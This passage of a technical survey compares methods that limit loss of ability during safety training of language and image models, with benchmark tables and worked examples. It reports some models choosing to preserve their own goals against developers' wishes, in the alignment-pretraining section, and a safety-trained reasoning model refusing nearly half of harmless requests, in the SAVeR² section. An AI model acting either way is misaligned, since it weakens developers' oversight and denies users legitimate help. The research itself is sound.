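and the layer's outputs on the general examples stay the same. The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null space. NSPO projects every safety gradient onto it.

Suppose a layer has the gradient (3, 4) and its input is (1, 0) for every general example. The projection again leaves (0, 4), so the layer's output for (1, 0) doesn't change. Unlike OGPSA's guarantee, this one holds for steps of any size.

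Real data, however, leave almost no exact null space, because the inputs from thousands of tokens have some component in nearly every direction. NSPO therefore calculates the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$, which measure how much the data use each direction, and treats any below 0.0005 as zero. If the example layer also received the input (0, 0.02), the second direction would have an eigenvalue of 0.0004, so NSPO would still allow updates in that direction. A step of size $\eta$ would then shift that input's output by $0.08\eta$. These shifts can add up over training, so the proof that NSPO preserves ability holds only approximately in practice. The proof also doesn't cover inputs unlike the 1,000 examples.

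| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| MATH | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

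Harmful answers became much rarer, and the only clear loss among these abilities was about 3 points on AlpacaEval for Llama. By comparison, DPO on safety labels lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 75.4% to 62.6%. The two methods differ in both the training algorithm and the safeguard, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the projection itself.

The paper's ablation is more informative because it uses GRPO throughout. Without any safeguard, GRPO made the models safe but considerably reduced their abilities. The usual KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original, prevented much of that loss but made the models much less safe. NSPO largely avoided both problems. But none of the paper's 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal, so over-refusal could have increased unnoticed.

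NSPO took 85 seconds per training step on Llama, compared with 81 for GRPO without a penalty and 108 with the KL penalty. It needs only a small general dataset. When Niu and colleagues increased the dataset from 500 to 2,000 examples, ability improved but safety declined, because a larger dataset uses more directions and leaves fewer for safety training. This method, too, has so far been tested only on language models. SAGE, the text-encoder method, is the closest counterpart for images, since it also preserves what the model computes for harmless prompts.

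### Changing only part of the image

In an image model, a developer can restrict where the picture may change. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, apply this to Stable Diffusion 1.4's habit of sexualizing harmless prompts, such as by drawing a nude torso for "A statue of a mermaid". They build on DRaFT, which trains a diffusion model directly on a reward by following the gradient back through the last denoising steps. Focus-N-Fix works as follows:

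1. The original model and the model in training draw the same prompt from the same noise, producing images $\hat I_0$ and $\hat I$.
2. A classifier for sexual content finds the pixels in $\hat I_0$ that contributed most to its verdict. These become a mask $M$, which is 1 in the problem area and 0 elsewhere.
3. Training raises the reward $r$ for a safer picture and penalizes changes outside the mask:

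$$r(\hat I) - \beta\,\big\|(1-M)\odot(\hat I_0-\hat I)\big\|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original picture has three dogs beside the statue and the new one has two, the missing dog raises the penalty even though the reward does not depend on the dogs. The mask is needed only in training, so the finished model generates images at its normal speed.

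In a test with 100 prompts and 11 raters per prompt, Focus-N-Fix made the image safer for 69% of prompts and less safe for 1%, compared with 59% and 11% for DRaFT. The image matched its prompt less well or had more visual flaws for 26% of prompts with Focus-N-Fix and 52% with DRaFT.

Xing and colleagues also tested for forgetting on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 varied prompts, with four images per prompt. They used an automatic judge to score how well each image matched its prompt, then subtracted the original model's score. Focus-N-Fix's score fell significantly less than DRaFT's on basic prompts, on perspective, and on properties and positioning. They don't report a significant advantage on quantity, the category for counting, although they name counting as an ability that safety training can destroy. The test is good evidence that the method limits forgetting in general, but not that it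 preserves counting.

Focus-N-Fix needs a classifier that can locate the problem, and it has to generate a second image for every training example. It helps little when the problem covers the whole image, because a mask that covers everything makes the method equivalent to DRaFT. Xing and colleagues also note that some faults, such as a missing object, are hard to locate. The penalty directly protects only the scenes in the training prompts, so any benefit for other prompts depends on how well the model generalizes.

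### Averaging the weights before and after

A simpler remedy is to let safety training do its damage and then move partway back. With $\theta_0$ for the old weights and $\theta$ for the new ones, the developer uses

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta$$

for some $a$ between 0 and 1. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared many ways to reduce the loss of ability from reinforcement learning on human feedback and found averaging particularly effective. They then chose a separate $a$ for different groups of layers, which improved the trade-off further. They tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B and confirmed it on Mistral-7B.

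Later work applied averaging more widely, although mostly to general instruction training rather than safety. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) splits the training data into portions, trains a model on each and merges the models. This preserved knowledge and reasoning better than several methods that filtered the data or restricted the training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that averaging can also restore calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), which Lin and colleagues had not measured.

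In safety training, averaging restores lost abilities but also removes some of the safety gain. In Sun and colleagues' results, averaging after SFT recovered 63% of what Qwen had lost on IFEval but gave up 52% of its safety gain on StrongREJECT. For Llama, the figures were 67% and 49%. The share of ability recovered was somewhat larger than the share of safety lost, but that loss may still be too large for a developer who needs a very safe model. Averaging requires no old data and almost no computation beyond testing a few values of $a$. However, it can't protect the safety gain, because it moves the model back towards its weights from before safety training without distinguishing useful changes from harmful ones.

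### Safety data in pretraining

If a model learned safe behaviour along with its other skills, safety post-training might have less to change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Each model then chose between two actions, one of which might be to preserve its own goals against its developers' wishes. The documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions that had no matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%.

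Most of the advantage survived ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for one that had not been trained on the documents.

The average score on seven ability benchmarks was 49% without the documents and 45% with them. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the loss to 2 points. Tice and colleagues describe this as a minimal safety tax, but some scores fell further than the average. With the documents throughout pretraining, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. The score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50%, fell from 66% to 55%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the expense of training limited the researchers to one model of each kind.

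When the documents are present from the start, the lower scores aren't catastrophic forgetting, because the model never had higher ones. Adding the documents late is closer to ordinary post-training. It also takes much less compute, because a developer can train an existing model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half replayed from earlier training. After post-training, the model that saw the documents late made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout.

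The test measures whether a model chooses well for itself, not whether it refuses requests for dangerous instructions. Every model in the experiment went through the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples in the SFT stage, so it remains unknown whether a better starting point would let developers do less post-training.

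## Limiting forgetting by training on the model's current outputs

AlignGuard's training images stay fixed as the model changes. In on-policy training, the model keeps generating new outputs, and a scoring function determines which become more likely. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found that language models usually forget less when trained this way. *SafeDiffusion-R1* applies on-policy training to image safety and presents it as a way to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Its model kept its compositional ability, but it's unclear how much of that was due to on-policy sampling.

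### From a prompt to an update

The method trains the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO, and it needs prompts but no example images. The scores come from HPSv2, a CLIP-type model that predicts which images people prefer. Before training, HPSv2 turns a few short texts into vectors. Five of them describe safe images, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three describe nudity or pornography. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is the "safe direction":

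$$v = \frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

Training then repeats these steps:

1. The current model draws 16 images for one prompt. They all start from the same noise, but the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, so they come out different.
2. HPSv2 turns the prompt into a vector $z_T$. If $z_T\cdot v$ is negative, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts its vector towards the safe direction, with $\alpha=0.5$:

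$$z_T' = \frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|}$$

3. Each image's reward $r_k$ is the cosine similarity between its own vector and $z_T'$, or $z_T$ if the prompt is safe.
4. The method compares each reward with the others in the group. With $\bar r$ for their average, $\sigma$ for their standard deviation and $\delta$ for a tiny constant, the "advantage" of image $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta}$$

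5. The update makes the denoising steps behind images with positive advantages more likely, and those behind images with negative advantages less likely.

The denoiser always receives the original prompt, and only the scoring uses the shifted vector. (The paper's pseudocode shifts the vectors of safe prompts too, so it's uncertain which version produced the results.)

Suppose a group has four images, with rewards of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.036, so the advantages are about −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Rewards of 0.070, 0.074, 0.076 and 0.080 would give the same advantages. This helps because harmless prompts typically get rewards of 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit images get less than 0.08, and the difference in scale could otherwise let one kind of prompt dominate training. But when all the images in a group are about equally good, the model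 learns from tiny and possibly meaningless differences.

The update also has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a denoising step under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that drew the image. Training maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The method uses $\varepsilon=0.0001$, which is very small. For an image with an advantage of 1.39, increasing $\rho$ from 1 to 1.0001 improves the objective, but increasing it further adds nothing. Each batch of images can therefore change the model only slightly.

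*SafeDiffusion-R1* adds a KL penalty to avoid catastrophic forgetting, but the penalty probably does very little. The paper estimates the divergence as $(\rho-1)-\log\rho$, which is about $5\times10^{-9}$ at $\rho=1.0001$. It also compares the model with its previous version instead of the base model, so the model could drift far in many small steps while the penalty stayed close to zero. The paper cites a divergence below 0.05 throughout training as evidence that the model didn't drift, but a divergence measured this way can't establish that.

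### Why steering works better than a penalty

A toy example shows why a simpler reward that only penalizes images for matching an unsafe prompt would fail. Each vector has two numbers, one for the scene and one for safety, and the safe direction is (0, 1). Steering changes the vector for the prompt "a naked man on a beach" from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.8, −0.1), which becomes (0.99, −0.12) after rescaling.

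| Image | Vector | Reward for matching the prompt | Penalty for matching it | Steered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naked man on a beach | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.87 |
| Clothed man on a beach | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated harmless image | (0, 1) | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

With the penalty, the unrelated image scores best, so the model learns to ignore the prompt. With steering, the best of the three is the clothed man on the beach. (Real scores are much closer together.)

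The ablations in *SafeDiffusion-R1* show the same difference. The unsafe score in the next table comes from a nudity detector. The "CLIP reward" is based on Safe-CLIP and is higher for images that match benign prompts and don't match unsafe ones.

| Reward | Benign prompts in training | Unsafe score | CLIPScore × 100 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 0.99 | 27.1 | 90.9 |
| Penalty only | None | 0.018 | 23.3 | 167.5 |
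| CLIP reward | 7,000 | 0.246 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| CLIP reward plus a penalty from a vision-language model | 7,000 | 0.151 | 28.4 | 103.4 |
| Steered reward | 7,000 | 0.002 | 28.7 | 98.5 |

All four training runs used fresh images from the current model, and one still ruined the output, so on-policy sampling alone doesn't protect quality. Steering made the model far safer than the ordinary CLIP reward did, but CLIPScore and FID were almost the same for both, so steering seems to have improved safety rather than retention.

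The choice of safe texts also matters. In a run with a larger set of texts written by ChatGPT, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%, about a quarter of the base model's. The larger set includes phrases such as "a cute animal photo" and "a delicious food photograph", so shifting a prompt towards it may reward pleasant pictures that don't match the prompt. But according to the supplement, the run on AlignGuard's prompts also used the larger set, and that run appears to have scored 48.8%. If so, the texts alone can't explain the low score.

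### Composition and image quality after training

*SafeDiffusion-R1* reports GenEval scores for two training mixtures. One contains about 1,900 prompts for nudity. The other adds more than 7,100 benign prompts, which resemble GenEval's own and cover counting, positions and attributes.

| GenEval task (% correct) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity prompts only | Nudity and benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
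| Single object | 97.8 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Two objects | 39.7 | 43.9 | 61.4 |
| Counting | 31.6 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Colours | 74.7 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| Position | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Attribute binding | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 42.1 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

The run with only nudity prompts is the better test of forgetting. Its score fell slightly for single objects and rose slightly on the other five tasks. This suggests that a model can keep its abilities without training on benign prompts if the reward gives it a sensible target for the unsafe ones.

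Most of the gain in the run with benign prompts came from prompts with two objects, where the score rose by more than half. Counting didn't improve, even though the training prompts covered it. The number of correct images went from 101 to 96 out of 320, a difference that could easily be chance. Benign prompts can only help with abilities that the reward can detect, and HPSv2 probably shares CLIP's weakness at counting, which may explain the lack of progress.

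FID rose from 37.4 to 52.3, the clearest sign of damage, while CLIPScore barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311. The paper attributes the rise in FID to training on generated images. That explanation can't be complete, because GRPO doesn't teach the model to imitate every image it generates, but makes some more likely and others less likely. If the choice of which images to make more likely were random, the updates would mostly cancel out and there would be no reason for the style to change.

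It seems more likely that the reward favoured a certain style. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, saw this with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to follow prompts about animals doing human activities, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like or artistic, although style was not an explicit part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are usually illustrations in the pretraining data, or that the scoring model recognizes simple cartoons more easily. HPSv2 may similarly give polished pictures higher scores than ordinary photographs. A change of style is less serious than a loss of composition, but it still matters to a user who wants an ordinary photograph.

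*SafeDiffusion-R1* also argues that competing methods often get good FID scores by making images less varied or too smooth. This argument is unconvincing for UCE and SPM, whose FIDs were within one point of the base model's. A simpler explanation for their scores is that they hardly changed harmless images.

The paper's abstract reports inappropriate images for 18.07% of the prompts in I2P and 15 exposed body parts found by a nudity detector, but these results come from two different models. The model with the 18.07% rate had 31 detections. The model with 15 detections had a higher rate of inappropriate images, 33.43%, and was slightly worse than the base model on harassment and illegal activity. The base model's overall rate was 48.9%, with 646 detections.

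### Were the fresh images responsible?

A researcher could isolate the effect of on-policy sampling by generating images once with the base model, scoring them with the same reward, and training a second model on that fixed set. *SafeDiffusion-R1* doesn't include this experiment or a run without the KL penalty.

Several other features of the method could have limited forgetting:

- It trains a rank-4 LoRA with about 2.4 million numbers, less than 0.3% of the denoiser's size.
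- The tight clipping keeps each update small.
- It skips the first 10 of the 50 denoising steps, when the image is mostly noise. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describe research in which the early steps set an image's structure and later ones refine it. Skipping them may therefore help preserve the layout, although the same weights operate at every step.

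The paper also exaggerates how new on-policy training is for image models, because it classifies DDPO as an offline method that uses images generated in advance. In fact, Black and colleagues alternate between generating images with the current model and updating it. One version of DDPO makes a single update per batch, and the other makes several, clipping them as GRPO does. *DPOK* (2023), which introduced a similar method at about the same time, describes both that method and DDPO as online.

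DDPO's results suggest that training on the model's current outputs is not enough to prevent forgetting. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for having small file sizes, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. The training used current outputs throughout, but nothing in the reward favoured keeping a background. Black and colleagues left the general problem of over-optimization, in which a model drifts too far from its original behaviour to be useful, for future work. Focus-N-Fix provides similar evidence from safety training. Focus-N-Fix and plain DRaFT both train on images from the current model, but DRaFT made prompt matching or visual quality worse for twice as many prompts as Focus-N-Fix did.

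*DPOK* comes closer to the missing comparison, although it was designed to improve prompt-following rather than safety. It compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on scored images, and analysed a KL penalty for both. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes produced oversaturated or unrealistic images. The KL penalty worked better with on-policy training, and together they raised the reward while maintaining image quality. According to Lamba and colleagues, the penalty in *DPOK* measures how far the model has moved from the original, so it can limit the total drift, unlike the one in *SafeDiffusion-R1*. The results support combining on-policy training with such a penalty.

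### Other on-policy approaches to image safety

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on unsafe prompts alone. Their reward is one minus a detector's estimate of the probability that the image contains nudity or other sexual content. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each half-finished image. The advantage of a denoising step is the actual reward minus this prediction:

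$$A_t = r(x_0,c)-V(x_t,c,t)$$

If the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 and the finished image receives 0.9, the advantage is 0.3. GRPO uses the same advantage for every denoising step of an image, whereas with a critic each step has its own advantage.

The trained model had 40 nudity detections on I2P, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adversarial prompts succeeded against it 9.7% of the time, compared with 21.1% for AdvUnlearn and 74.6% for MACE. Its CLIPScore was 30.3, about one point below Stable Diffusion 1.4's. The erasure method CPE also had 40 detections but kept a CLIPScore of 31.2, so training on current outputs did not give the best retention at this level of safety.

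This reward, like the penalty in the earlier ablation, gives no credit for following the prompt, yet the images didn't collapse, probably because the reward can't exceed 1. Once the detector finds nothing wrong, moving further from the prompt doesn't increase the reward. The CLIP penalty, by contrast, keeps rewarding images for matching the prompt less. Vysotskyi and colleagues looked at images from different stages of training and found that the model often replaced the unwanted content with something plausible. However, they did not test composition, and they note that retention could get worse on other kinds of prompts because nothing in the training explicitly protects it.

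They also used the method to remove each of 20 everyday objects and tested whether the model could still draw the others:

| Method | Target object removed | Other objects still drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| On-policy training with a critic | 95.4% | 81.6% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% |

The on-policy method retained much more than the two methods that removed almost as much, but it still lost a good deal. SalUn retained the most here, although it did severe damage when used to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. So a method's retention on one erasure task doesn't reliably predict its retention on another.

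Reinforcement learning can also make an image model safer without changing its weights. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, freeze the image model and train a small network that intervenes during generation. At selected denoising steps, this network chooses a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1, and the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t-\kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

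Here $\epsilon_t$ is the original noise prediction, $d_t$ is the part of it that points towards unsafe content, and $\kappa$ sets the maximum intervention strength. If $a_t=0$, the step is unchanged. The reward favours safe, attractive images that match the prompt, and it penalizes strong interventions and large departures from the original model's image.

The image model can't forget anything in this setup, but its outputs can still get worse if the network intervenes on harmless prompts. The approach also suits a hosted service better than a published model, because anyone with the model's weights can run it without the intervention.

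### On-policy safety training for reasoning models

*SAVeR²* compares on-policy training with supervised training more directly, although on language models. The opening round of SFT uses only 100 examples. Sun and colleagues then remove the easiest harmful prompts and reasoning problems from the GRPO data, because a model learns little from prompts it almost always answers well. GPT-4o scores the safety answers using notes, written for each prompt, on what a good answer should contain. The mathematics reward comes from checking the final answer, and the coding reward comes from running the code.

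The method also adjusts the safety gradient $g_s$ whenever it conflicts with the gradient $g_r$ from the reasoning problems:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

Suppose the reasoning gradient $g_r$ is (1, 0). The method changes a safety gradient of (−3, 4), which would harm reasoning, to (0, 4). It leaves a safety gradient of (3, 4) unchanged because that would also help reasoning, whereas OGPSA would remove the component along $g_r$. The method computes $g_r$ from the model's current answers, so $g_r$ stays up to date during training.

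As with OGPSA, the guarantee holds only for very small steps. To keep as much of the safety gradient as possible, the method also selects the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict with it least. This leaves out the examples that most need protection, because safety training could do the most harm on the problems whose gradients conflict most.

Sun and colleagues tested three DeepSeek reasoning models. In the next table, "ability" is the average of two mathematics benchmarks, two coding benchmarks and a knowledge test. Plain GRPO uses a single reward for whether the response is safe.

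| Model and measure | Before | SFT on STAR-1 | Plain GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ability | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 1.5B, safety | 31.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| 7B, ability | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 7B, safety | 44.0 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 92.8 |
| 14B, ability | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| 14B, safety | 65.8 | 87.2 | 82.1 | 94.3 |

Plain GRPO lost less ability than SFT on all three models, but the difference was less than a point for the two smaller ones. GRPO had a clear advantage only on the largest model, and there the SFT model was safer. On-policy sampling alone therefore reduced forgetting modestly at best.

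The full method lowered the 7B model's average score by 0.7 points and slightly raised the other models' averages. Changes this small could be chance, since one of the mathematics benchmarks has only 30 questions, and a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points. The 7B model lost much more on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where its score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or by ten problems out of 166. The method also made the reasoning of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 considerably safer, while the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

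It's harder to tell which part of the method protects reasoning. Without the reasoning problems, the 7B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 93.1% to 90.6% and its LiveCodeBench score from 33.7% to 30.1%. Without the gradient adjustment, the scores were 90.6% and 32.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that both parts help. But removing one of the safety rewards also lowered the MATH-500 score to 90.6%, and removing another lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 30.1%. Neither reward is meant to protect mathematics or coding, so the differences may reflect variation between runs. It's also unclear whether the reasoning problems train the model or only constrain the safety update, because the paper's formulas add the reasoning gradient to the adjusted safety gradient, while its pseudocode uses only the adjusted safety gradient.

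The benign prompts here, which have a different purpose than those in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, are harmless requests that look dangerous. The model earns a reward for explaining why they are harmless and then answering them. When trained without these prompts, the 7B model refused 48% of harmless requests on average across three benchmarks, compared with 5% before safety training. With them, it refused 22%, but its average safety score on two benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version trained without these prompts, so the 7B model that kept nearly all its reasoning ability apparently also refused almost half of the harmless requests.
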